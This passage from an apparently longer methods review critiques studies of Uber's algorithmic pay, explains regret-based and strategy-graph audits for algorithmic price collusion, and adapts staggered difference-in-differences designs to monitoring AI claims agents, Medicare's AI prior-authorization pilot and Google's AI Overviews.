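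The estimate of Uber's share also depends on how discounts are counted. If Uber takes £4 off a £20 fare and pays the driver £14, Binns and colleagues count its share as £6 out of £20, or 30%, although Uber keeps only £2 of the £16 that the passenger pays. They argue that the full price shows what Uber thinks the trip is worth. Their method is a reasonable way to study how Uber values trips, but it overstates how much money the company keeps.

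### Inequality between drivers

To follow the same people over time, the researchers selected the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, with 93 earning less and 21 earning more. Binns and colleagues call this a larger fall than the one across all drivers, which can be right only if these figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation.

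The 93 drivers who lost pay and the 21 who gained had earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay then diverged. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it seems, because the researchers grouped drivers by whether their pay had risen. Groups chosen that way would show different changes in pay in any year, even if the gains were due to luck alone. But in that case, the drivers who lost pay would usually have earned more than the others beforehand, and they had not. Repeating the comparison for an earlier year would show how much divergence is normal.

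### Could drivers still predict their pay?

Drivers complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained regressions on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared deviations from average pay)

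Perfect predictions score 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

| Year of training data | R² for pay in 2023 | R² for pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | – | 0.89 |

Regressions trained on any year from 2016 to 2020 score at least 0.63 when predicting pay in 2024. These results do not support Binns and colleagues' conclusion that data from before 2022 predict pay in 2023 and 2024 consistently badly. The score of −54 is also suspicious. It means the squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average, although a regression trained on 2017 data did well for the same target year. A variable whose meaning changed could cause such errors, and in February 2022 Uber changed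 how it recorded fares.

The score of 0.89 in the last row suggests that pay under the new system follows a pattern that someone with enough data could learn, but a single driver has far less data than the researchers had. Uber responds that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, but this doesn't help them decide when and where to work.

### Projecting the old trend forward

The UK study has the form of an interrupted time series, a run of measurements with a known date at which something changed. The usual method is to fit the level and trend before that date, project them forward as the counterfactual, and compare the projection with what happened. The regression is

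y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃(t − T)D_t + ε_t

Here y_t is hourly pay in period t, and T is the first period under the new system. D_t is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is the jump at the change, and β₃ is the change in the trend. The estimated effect in a later period t is β₂ + β₃(t − T). The break test for German petrol stations also measured a jump, but it did not include a trend, and the date of the jump had to be found by searching.

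Here is an invented example, in pounds per hour, with the change at the start of quarter 5.

| Quarter | Actual pay | Projected pay | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 20.70 | – | – |
| 3 | 20.40 | – | – |
| 4 | 20.10 | – | – |
| 5 | 19.30 | 19.80 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 18.90 | 19.50 | −0.60 |
| 7 | 18.50 | 19.20 | −0.70 |
| 8 | 18.10 | 18.90 | −0.80 |

Average pay fell by £1.85, from £20.55 in the first four quarters to £18.70 in the last four. But pay was already falling by 30p a quarter, which accounts for £1.20 of the drop. The average effect of the change is the remaining 65p.

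Binns and colleagues compared averages rather than estimating this regression. Their comparison assumes that pay would have stayed level without dynamic pricing. They describe real hourly pay as roughly flat since 2016, which gives that assumption some support. But the pandemic makes any projection doubtful, because a trend line fitted from 2016 would include the lockdowns and one fitted from 2021 would mostly capture the recovery. If pay was temporarily high in 2022 because passengers had returned faster than drivers, it would have fallen in 2023 even without dynamic pricing.

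### What else changed in 2023

Even a good projection can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. Drivers at a workshop the researchers held blamed longer waits on a recruitment drive, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. The longer waits were not an effect of dynamic pricing if Uber would have recruited those drivers anyway, but they were if the new system attracted them. Hall and colleagues found a similar effect in the United States, where higher fares led drivers to work more hours.

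Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the causal effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, and they list demand, traffic and the number of drivers among the things that may have changed. The University of Oxford nevertheless announced in *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

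The volunteers may also differ from the UK's roughly 100,000 other Uber drivers. About 58% were under 40, compared with 52% in a 2019 study that used Uber's own data and 32% of all London private-hire drivers. Their reasons for taking part are a bigger concern. The researchers used data that Uber supplied from October 2023 onwards, after the change, when drivers whose pay had dropped had the most reason to ask for their records. That would make the average fall in pay look larger than it was.

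Uber said that it did not recognize the figures and that UK drivers earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, more than they earned a year earlier (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study that finds drivers see drop in pay*, 2025). Total earnings can rise while each driver earns less. For example, 80,000 drivers earning £12,000 each in a quarter would make £960 million together, while 100,000 drivers earning £10,000 each would make £1 billion. Uber could settle the dispute by publishing hourly pay, including waiting time, for all its drivers.

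Worker Info Exchange's estimate that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year is weak. TaxiPoint reports that it assumes Uber's share rose from 20% to 30%, as it did globally. In the UK records, Uber's share rose only from 20% to 25% in 2021, and the mean was still 25% under dynamic pricing.

### Three American drivers

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School has made a similar argument about the United States. His 2025 study, *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine*, attributed Uber's financial turnaround to the growing share of fares it took under upfront pricing, the American name for setting each trip's fare and pay individually. Uber denies that it became profitable by raising prices and taking a larger share.

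Sherman's follow-up in 2026 covers nine years of records from three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who made about 50,000 trips in total. Uber's share of fares was at most 20% a decade ago and passed 50% in some cities in 2026, according to Business Insider's *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026). The evidence is weaker than the number of trips suggests, because it describes the experience of only three people, though in great detail. They came to Sherman through an app that drivers use to analyse their earnings.

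Fares and pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and the gap widened faster after upfront pricing arrived in 2022. Comparing average shares before and after 2022 would overstate the effect of upfront pricing by including a trend that began three years earlier. An interrupted time series would count only the acceleration as the effect of upfront pricing.

Estimates of Uber's share vary widely. Another source is *FairFare* (2025), a project that collects American drivers' records. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) includes Uber's last published worldwide figure.

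| Source | Trips covered | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | 258 UK drivers, after the change | 25% mean, 29% median |
| *FairFare* | Volunteers in the United States | 30% |
| Sherman | Three US drivers, 2026 | Over 50% in some cities |
| Uber's earnings report | Worldwide, second quarter of 2023 | 29.3% |
| Uber's blog | Third quarter of 2025 | 21% |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The *FairFare* calculation divides an average fee of $7.44 by an average charge of $24.71, which seems to include $2.82 in tips. Without the tips, the share would be 34%. Uber's estimate of about 20% for the United States leaves out insurance costs, which explains some of the gap between its figures and Sherman's. Researchers who want to measure a change should use one definition of the share throughout.

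### Every trip in Chicago

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report every trip, so its records don't depend on which drivers volunteer their data. The city has published about 300 million trips from August 2018 to December 2022 and at least 167 million since then. Each record gives the start and end times, the distance, the pickup and drop-off locations, and the fare, tip and fees.

*Chicago Ridehail Charts*, a set of online charts updated in September 2026, uses a random sixteenth of these trips to measure how far fares depart from a simple formula. For each month, it fits

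fare = base + a × minutes + b × miles + residual

If the formula gives $18 for a trip and the passenger paid $23, the residual is $5. Larger residuals mean that fares depend more on things other than time and distance. The charts break the residuals down by neighbourhood and hour, and show that rush-hour passengers pay more than the formula predicts. Residuals don't measure algorithmic pricing alone, because the older surge multipliers also produced them. Residuals in dollars will also grow if all fares rise by the same percentage, so researchers should divide them by the average fare.

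Volunteers' records could not support such a detailed breakdown of a whole city's fares. But Chicago's records omit drivers' pay, waiting time and travel time to pickups, so they cannot be used to calculate hourly pay or Uber's share of the fare. These omissions matter especially because the 2022 change in America mainly concerned pay. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported that Uber had already been using an algorithm to set passengers' fares.

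The two kinds of record would be more useful together. Researchers could check whether volunteers' trips resemble the city's trips in length, time and place, and give more weight to the types of trip that volunteers' records under-represent. This would show whether volunteers drive unusual routes or hours, but it would not correct for volunteers who joined because their pay had fallen. Worker Info Exchange has called on UK city governments to publish better data on ride-hailing.

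### Cities that changed at different dates

A comparison group would have improved the UK study most. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and extended it to the rest of the country by the summer, so for a few months some drivers were still on the old system. If hourly pay fell by £1.50 in London over those months and by 90p in cities that had not yet changed, a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect would be −60p. Subtracting the 90p would remove the effect of anything that affected the whole country, such as a national recruitment drive, but not of changes peculiar to London. Comparing whole cities also limits interference, since drivers in Manchester rarely compete with drivers in London.

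Uber has not published the date of the switch for each city, but the drivers' records could probably supply it. Pay under the old system followed fixed rates per mile and per minute, so the switch would be the week when pay stopped matching those rates. This break would be clearer than those in German fuel prices. However, most of the volunteers worked in London, so the comparison group would be small. It would also disappear by the summer, before slower changes in drivers' hours were complete.

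American cities also switched to algorithmic pay at different dates, and *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2025) uses a staggered difference-in-differences design to study the 2022 switch. Kala finds that algorithmic pay reduced drivers' average earnings per trip and increased inequality between them, which supports part of the UK account with a stronger design. Kala also finds that it improved allocative efficiency, meaning it made better use of drivers. Drivers who fit in more trips can earn less per trip without earning less per hour. For example, a driver who goes from two trips an hour at $12 to 2.2 trips at $11 earns $24.20 instead of $24. UK drivers waited longer after the change, so they did not make up the difference with more trips.

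## Statistical audits of a single seller's price data

A statistical audit of one seller's records needs no comparison group, so it can be used even when every seller switches to a new system at about the same time. It tests whether the seller's prices were the most profitable responses to the conditions it faced. A competitive seller undercuts its rival whenever that would earn it more, but a colluding seller keeps its price up and forgoes the extra profit, whether its managers agreed to do so or its software learned to. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing pricing algorithms for this lost profit, which they call regret.

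### Regret and calibrated regret

Suppose that each unit costs the seller c, and that it would sell x_t(p) units at price p in round t, given what its rivals charged. Its profit is

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p)

External regret compares the seller's actual prices p_t over T rounds with the best single price:

external regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σ_t [u_t(p) − u_t(p_t)]

Calibrated regret compares them with the best replacement for each price the seller used:

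calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ_t [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge €9 whenever you charged €10, and keep every other price". A rule may also replace every price with a single fixed price, so calibrated regret is never lower than external regret.

A hypothetical shop sells a product that costs it €4 a unit. It charges €6 in weeks when it knows demand is weak and €10 in strong weeks. Its rival also charges €10 in strong weeks, and the shop could have undercut it at €9.

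| Week | Price charged | Profit at €6 | Profit at €9 | Profit at €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weak) | €6 | €100 | €50 | €30 |
| 2 (weak) | €6 | €100 | €50 | €30 |
| 3 (strong) | €10 | €200 | €330 | €300 |
| 4 (strong) | €10 | €200 | €330 | €300 |
| Total | €800 earned | €600 | €760 | €660 |

The best single price, €9, would have earned €760, which is less than the €800 the shop made. The shop's external regret is therefore (760 − 800) ÷ 4 = −€10 a week, which shows no sign of a problem. But charging €9 instead of €10 would have earned €30 more in each strong week, so its calibrated regret is 60 ÷ 4 = €15 a week. The overcharging doesn't show up in external regret because the shop gains more from knowing which weeks are weak than it loses by overcharging in the strong ones.

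External regret can fail as a test even when sellers have no such knowledge. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a rival can steer a common type of learning software into charging high prices, with both sellers earning more than under competition and neither having external regret. The software rates each price by its average profit over the whole history. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that software minimizing calibrated regret starts collecting fresh evidence when it changes its price, so outdated averages don't distort its choices.

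Both measures hold rivals' prices fixed. The shop might object that its rival would have matched a cut to €9 the following week, making the cut unprofitable. The audit is designed to disregard this objection because fear of retaliation sustains collusion. American courts have been reluctant to disregard it. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues cite, Judge Breyer asked how a court could make a firm ignore its rivals' probable responses when setting its prices. The audit provides a measurable answer, but some sellers whose conduct is currently legal would fail it.

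### From records to a verdict

A seller's records show how much it sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. The 2024 audit estimates those missing quantities using randomness in the algorithm's choices. In each round, the algorithm gives every possible price some probability and draws one. The seller records the probabilities, the price drawn and the quantity sold.

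The auditor then estimates sales at each price:

estimated x_t(p) = x_t(p) ÷ π_t(p) if the seller charged p, and 0 if it did not

Here π_t(p) is the probability of charging p in round t. Suppose the shop has a 10% chance of charging €9 in a strong week and sells 66 units whenever it does. The auditor counts each strong week at €9 as 66 ÷ 0.1 = 660 units and every other strong week as zero. In ten typical strong weeks, one is at €9, so the average is 66, the correct figure. But each week's estimate is either 0 or 660, so the auditor needs many weeks to get a reliable average.

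Next, the auditor calculates calibrated regret for every cost in a plausible range and takes the lowest result, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt. The seller passes if

lowest estimated regret + error margin ≤ 2r

where r is the regret that the regulator is prepared to tolerate. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will almost certainly pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will almost certainly fail. A seller that has experimented too little has a large error margin and fails, so the burden of proof is on the seller.

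The number of rounds that guarantees this accuracy is

T = 2 ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p_max ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π_min + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest price, π_min is the lowest probability the algorithm gives any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With five prices up to €10, a minimum probability of 1%, a tolerated regret of 50 cents and a 5% chance of error, the audit needs about 1.4 billion rounds. A fuel station that set a new price every hour would take 160,000 years to produce that many. The formula allows for the least favourable patterns of demand, so less data may be enough in practice.

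Halving the tolerated regret alone quadruples the data required. To give each of the five prices a 1% chance, an algorithm can pick a price at random in 5% of rounds. This can lose the seller up to 50 cents a round, which is all the regret the regulator tolerates. A stricter limit therefore requires less frequent random pricing, and halving both the limit and each price's minimum probability multiplies the data required by about 16. The 2025 paper concludes that the audit suits online markets with very frequent transactions.

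### Prices the seller never tries

Many sellers never use certain prices. A shop that charges €2.99 but never €3.00, for example, cannot pass the 2024 audit unless it changes its algorithm. The 2025 version removes this requirement by calculating pessimistic regret, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales. For a price the seller did not try, the auditor assumes sales would have equaled those at the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the highest possible demand.

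Suppose a shop pays €4 for each unit it sells. In strong weeks it sells 50 units at €10, or 100 when it occasionally tries €6, but it never tries €9. Sales at €9 could be anywhere from 50 to 100 units. The auditor assumes 100, which would give a profit of €500, so the shop seems to lose €200 a week by charging €10. The true loss is €30. If the shop also tries €8 and sells 76 units, the auditor assumes 76 units at €9, and the apparent loss falls to €80. To pass, a seller therefore needs evidence from prices just below the ones it normally charges. A seller that never changes its price will usually fail, even if that price is competitive.

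Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit can pass more sellers than this one and still reliably fail those with lasting regret. They also show that the audit can replace the algorithm's probabilities with the share of recent rounds in which the seller charged each price. This works if the algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, but there is no test yet for whether it does.

### How an unknown cost can hide a high price

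Auditors rarely know a seller's exact costs, and this uncertainty can change the result of an audit. In a simulation from the 2025 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers use a simple form of Q-learning that does not remember past prices. After a million rounds, most runs settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because 0.60 is close to the best price for a seller with that higher cost. If the regret limit were 0.006, the seller would pass when the auditor thought its cost might be 0.3, even though it would fail if the auditor knew its true cost.

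This comparison leaves out the error margin, which by the audit's formula would be about 150 after a million rounds at 95% confidence. No seller in the simulation can earn more than 0.95 a round, so the seller would fail whatever its cost. More data would shrink the margin but not solve the problem, because true regret was also low at an assumed cost of 0.25. Even with the cost known, the audit has to detect a small loss. The first seller's price was 20% above the competitive level, but its regret was only about 7% of its profit.

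A manager who deliberately enters an inflated cost into the software could hide a high price in the same way. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market, and say that regulators could also require software suppliers to record the costs their customers enter. Conduct tests have a similar problem because high rents may reflect high costs.

The audit also assumes that costs stay constant. If a station raises its pump price to cover a rise in wholesale fuel prices, the audit could wrongly flag this as overcharging. For fuel, an auditor could instead use each day's wholesale price as the cost.

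### What passing and failing mean

A seller can fail an audit without colluding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned each player a value for advertising and had them bid in simulated auctions. Players with high values kept their regret low, but those with low values bid far too much. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) reports that many real advertisers also had high regret relative to the value of what they were buying.

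Hartline and colleagues accept that sellers who simply price badly will fail the audit. They argue that this matters little, because firms buy pricing software to raise profit and good algorithms are readily available. That argument reasonably supports requiring every algorithm to pass, but it does not justify treating those that fail as colluders.

A seller can also fail the audit by charging too little. If the invented shop had charged €6 every week, its calibrated regret would have been €40 a week instead of €15, although its customers would have paid less. A regulator concerned about overcharging could count only the profit the seller lost by not charging lower prices.

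Prices in a market can be high even if one seller passes the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that when one seller uses software with no calibrated regret, a second can profit by choosing its prices from a fixed distribution that never responds to the first. Both then charge more than they would under competition, and both earn more. The second seller would fail the audit, so an authority needs to test every seller in the market.

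If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing its own prices alone. With few sellers, prices may still be well above cost. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that audits of one bidder at a time can miss coordination that shows only in how several bidders' choices move together.

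### Audits or bans on sharing information

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that audits are a better way to regulate learning algorithms than laws that ban all exchange of information between them. They base this on a proof that, in some games, an algorithm cannot eliminate calibrated regret without profiting from information that emerges during play.

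The paper illustrates this with a choice between three options. One yields 0.5 a round in the first half of a game and −1 in the second, another yields −1 and then 1, and the third always yields zero. No single option yields more than zero over the whole game, but an algorithm with no calibrated regret must average at least 0.25 a round, which it can do only by responding to the change halfway through. A law that prevented algorithms from learning anything from market outcomes would therefore rule out some algorithms that compete.

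The proof uses specially constructed games, which may not resemble real markets. It also gives little reason to oppose narrower laws such as San Francisco's, which restricts only competitors' private data, because the algorithms in the proof learn only from their own results. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information. They also recommend legal protection for algorithms that pass an audit.

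### Looking for punishment in the pricing rule

A seller's records show how it behaved in situations that arose, but not how it would have responded to a price cut that nobody tried. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes testing a fixed copy of each seller's pricing rule. The auditor enters every possible combination of recent prices and records what the sellers would charge next. The auditor then draws a strategy graph, in which an arrow links each combination to the one that would follow it.

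With two sellers and three prices (low, medium and high), there are nine price combinations. In one competitive graph, all nine lead straight to both sellers charging the low price, where they stay. In one collusive graph, the sellers stay at the high price, but after almost any departure from it, both charge the low price as punishment before returning to the high one. The researchers measure this pattern in three main ways.

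| Measure | Competitive graph | Collusive graph |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor in-degree: combinations that lead directly to the final one, including itself | 9 | 2 |
| Maximum betweenness: combinations whose path includes the busiest intermediate one, including itself | 1 | 8 |
| Average path length: steps to the final combination | 0.9 | 1.7 |

An auditor can compute these measures without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high. The researchers tested them on 1,800 simulated pairs of Q-learning algorithms with 15 prices each, and compared them with the profit gain measure that Calvano and colleagues used. The correlations were −0.67 for in-degree, 0.67 for betweenness and 0.57 for path length. The measures are useful, but even the strongest correlations leave more than half the variation in profit gain unexplained. There is no established cut-off, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress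 that a suspicious graph is not a finding of collusion.

The method misses sellers that would respond to a price cut by competing forever, because their graphs lack a path back to the high price. Algorithms rarely learned to respond this way in the simulations. The method also misses high prices that do not depend on punishment. The Q-learning sellers in the 2025 regret simulation had no memory of past prices, so every combination of prices would lead directly to the final one, and their graph would look perfectly competitive. A regret audit could detect them if it had accurate costs and enough data.

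Strategy graphs grow quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. With 15 possible prices, two sellers with one period of memory have 225 combinations, but three sellers with two periods have more than 11 million. Real software may keep learning, choose prices at random or respond to information that the auditor does not have. The auditor must also check that the copy of the software is the one the seller uses. Pricing software could behave differently during an audit, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests.

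### Access and use on real markets

Both kinds of audit require more than public prices. The German fuel records, for example, contain no sales figures, so researchers cannot calculate a station's regret from them.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, with every price in use, and a range for its cost | Mathematical proofs |
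| 2025 regret audit | The same, but the seller need not use every price | Proofs and simulations |
| Strategy graph | Answers from every competing seller's pricing rule | Simulations |

Researchers have not yet run any of these audits on a real market, but they have applied a related test to procurement auctions in Japan. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) found that surprisingly few losing bids were close to the winning bid. The lowest bidder wins these auctions, so winners could often have asked for slightly more and still won. In extreme cases, passing up that profit is inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders knew.

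The test needs every firm's bids but no random experiments, because the auction rules determine whether a different bid would have won. It also allows a firm's costs to vary from one contract to the next. No such rule determines how many customers a shop or fuel station would have gained by charging less, so an auditor has to estimate this from the prices the seller tries.

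## Using these designs to monitor AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with limited supervision. Companies can let agents make decisions that used to require staff, such as whether to pay an insurance claim. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) write in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased in recent years, particularly among private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people.

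Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour and effects after its release. When an agent decides insurance claims, nobody can observe what the insurer would have decided without it. Monitoring pricing software involves the same problem. Researchers can adapt most of the designs used to study fuel, rents and rides if someone keeps the right records.

### An agent that decides insurance claims

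Suppose a technology company supplies an agent to several health insurers. The agent reads a patient's claim, medical records and policy, then approves the claim, denies it or asks the doctor for more information. Its objective is to cut spending on treatment that the policy doesn't cover. This objective doesn't count the loss to a patient when the agent denies a valid claim.

| In the market studies | For the claims agent |
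|---|---|
| Date a station or landlord adopted the software | Date an insurer let the agent issue decisions |
| Sudden change in how a station sets prices | Model update, or a change in the agent's logs |
| Margins, rents and occupancy | Denials, successful appeals and delay |
| Share of a neighbourhood using the same software | Share of a region's patients whose insurers use the same provider |
| Matched fare requests | Matched test claims |

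Treatment begins in the quarter when an insurer first lets the agent issue decisions, which may be months after it signs the contract. The unit of analysis is one insurer in one quarter, and the comparison group is the insurers that never adopt the agent. Staff at those insurers may use older software, so the estimate compares the agent with whatever insurers would otherwise have used.

The denial rate is the number of denials divided by the number of claims, and successful appeals should also be divided by claims rather than by appeals. Suppose an insurer denies 100 of every 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 20 of these denials and win 8. With the agent, it denies 160, and patients appeal 40 and win 12. Successful appeals have risen from 8 to 12 per 1,000 claims, but the share of appeals that succeed has fallen from 40% to 30%, which looks like an improvement. Delay should be measured from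 the first submission to the final decision, and the data should include claims still awaiting a decision, since leaving them out would drop the longest delays.

Here are invented denial rates, in percent, for two groups of adopters and for insurers that never adopt.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters in quarter 3 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
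| Adopters in quarter 5 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.6 | 12.9 |
| Never-adopters | 11.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

The researcher can apply the Callaway and Sant'Anna formula from the rent study, which takes each group's change since its last quarter before adoption and subtracts the never-adopters' change over the same quarters. For the earlier adopters in quarter 3, this gives (12.4 − 10.2) − (11.4 − 11.2) = 2.0 percentage points. The effect for the later adopters in quarter 5 is also 2.0 points. In the second quarter of use, the effect is 3.0 points for both groups, or 30 extra denials per 1,000 claims.

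The researcher can use the same formula to check trends before adoption. For the later adopters, it gives 0.0, −0.1 and 0.0 points in quarters 1 to 3, so their denial rates followed nearly the same trend as those of never-adopters. If the estimates had risen steadily towards adoption, the researcher would have had reason to suspect that insurers were already becoming stricter when they bought the agent.

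The check can't detect whether an insurer tightened its rules in the same quarter as it adopted the agent. Claims that the agent doesn't handle can help detect this. Staff still decide hospital claims, so if adopters' denials of those claims also rise by 1 point relative to never-adopters, a policy change may explain 1 of the 3 points. But if the agent gave staff more time to scrutinize hospital claims, the agent caused that 1-point rise too.

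Doctors may also stop submitting claims that the agent usually denies, in which case the denial rate falls while patients get less treatment. A monitor should therefore count claims submitted and treatments received, as well as denials. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends that anyone comparing outcomes before and after an AI deployment report earlier trends and changes in the population. Doctors' own use of AI may also affect denials. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compares claim denials between doctors who use AI to write their clinical notes and doctors who don't. If such tools spread fastest among doctors who deal with the insurers that adopted the agent, the estimate of the agent's effect would include the tools' effect on denials.

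### Medicare's AI review pilot

Medicare is running a programme much like this example. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), the six-year trial began on 1 January 2026 and tests using AI and other technology to review selected services in six states. Doctors in those states must either request approval in advance, known as prior authorization, or risk a later review of the bill. Private companies assess the requests with AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

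Neprash and Barnett published the first study of the pilot in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared the use of services in the six states with use elsewhere over the first six months. The table shows the changes the study found, as reported in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Relative change |
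|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% | −19% |
| Services planned for the pilot but never included | −2% | +5% | −7% |

Levin-Scherz gives the first two effects as about 15% and 20%, so the published estimates probably include adjustments that these raw changes leave out. The services in the last row are a negative control, an outcome that the pilot should not have affected. Their relative change was not statistically significant, but it was more than a third as large as the others. If it reflects a real difference in trends between the two groups of states, removing it would leave a fall of about 13% for each kind of service in the pilot.

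The data come from electronic health records, which the review companies don't control. The records count treatments, not just decisions, so they include the effect on patients whose doctors never asked for approval. But they cover all patients, not only those on Medicare, which dilutes the measured effect. If half the patients who receive an injection were on Medicare and nobody else was affected, an 18% fall overall would mean a 36% fall among Medicare patients.

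The study can't isolate the effect of AI, because the pilot introduced prior authorization and AI review together. For example, Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the company reviewing Ohio's requests had not finished its software a month before the launch. The company told Medicare's agency it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Any fall in Ohio during that time would have come from paperwork or doctors' expectations, since the AI was not denying anything.

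Comparing companies would not solve this, because each of the six companies handles one state, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025). A difference between companies could equally be a difference between states. All six states also started on the same day, and their use of these services was unusually high beforehand, so it might have fallen anyway.

The effect faded between the first and second quarters. Doctors may have learned how to get approval, or patients may have postponed treatment and then received it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study can't determine whether patients needed the treatment they missed. A report from Sen. Cantwell's office provides more direct evidence of harm from delay. Using data from 16 hospitals in Washington State, it found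 that patients waited two to four times longer for procedures in the pilot. Because the hospitals' association supplied the data and the senator opposes the pilot, waiting times still need to be published for every state.

### Model updates and staged releases

An insurer that adopted the agent two years ago may now be using a very different system, because the provider has updated the model several times. Each update gives the researcher another date around which to compare outcomes. If one provider updates its agent in March and a rival provider does not, the rival's customers can serve as the comparison group.

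*Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) uses model releases in this way to study data centres' demand for electricity. For each release, the researchers build a data set that compares regions linked to the releasing company's data centres with regions the release has not yet affected. Stacking these data sets to estimate an average effect avoids forbidden comparisons. The approach suits the claims agent if updates are far enough apart and insurers don't rewrite the agent's instructions in the same week as an update.

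A company may also launch one system in different countries at different times. Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the usual search results, to all American users in May 2024 but did not show them by default in the EU until early 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this delay to estimate how many visits Wikipedia lost. They compared English articles with their German and French versions, using about 500,000 English-German pairs and 530,000 English-French pairs.

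The table shows average monthly visits from search engines per article in the German comparison.

| | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Later ÷ earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Dividing 0.843 by 0.892 gives 0.945, so English traffic fell by about 5.5% relative to German traffic. The researchers estimate a fall of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. They compare proportions because English articles get almost seven times as many visits. Subtracting visit counts instead would give a loss of 595 visits per article, or 14%, because it assumes that a small wiki and a large one would lose equal numbers of readers.

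About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If AI Overviews affected only American readers, their visits must have fallen by about 14%. The actual fall was probably smaller, because Google extended the feature to other countries in August 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15% for the whole English edition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

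The comparison with German and French accounts for a general decline in search traffic, but not for a decline specific to English. OpenAI made GPT-4o, a more capable model, available to free users of ChatGPT in the same week as Google's American launch. If English speakers adopted it faster, the estimate includes some of its effect. The data also begin in December 2023, so they can't show whether English traffic normally drops more than German and French traffic between winter and summer.

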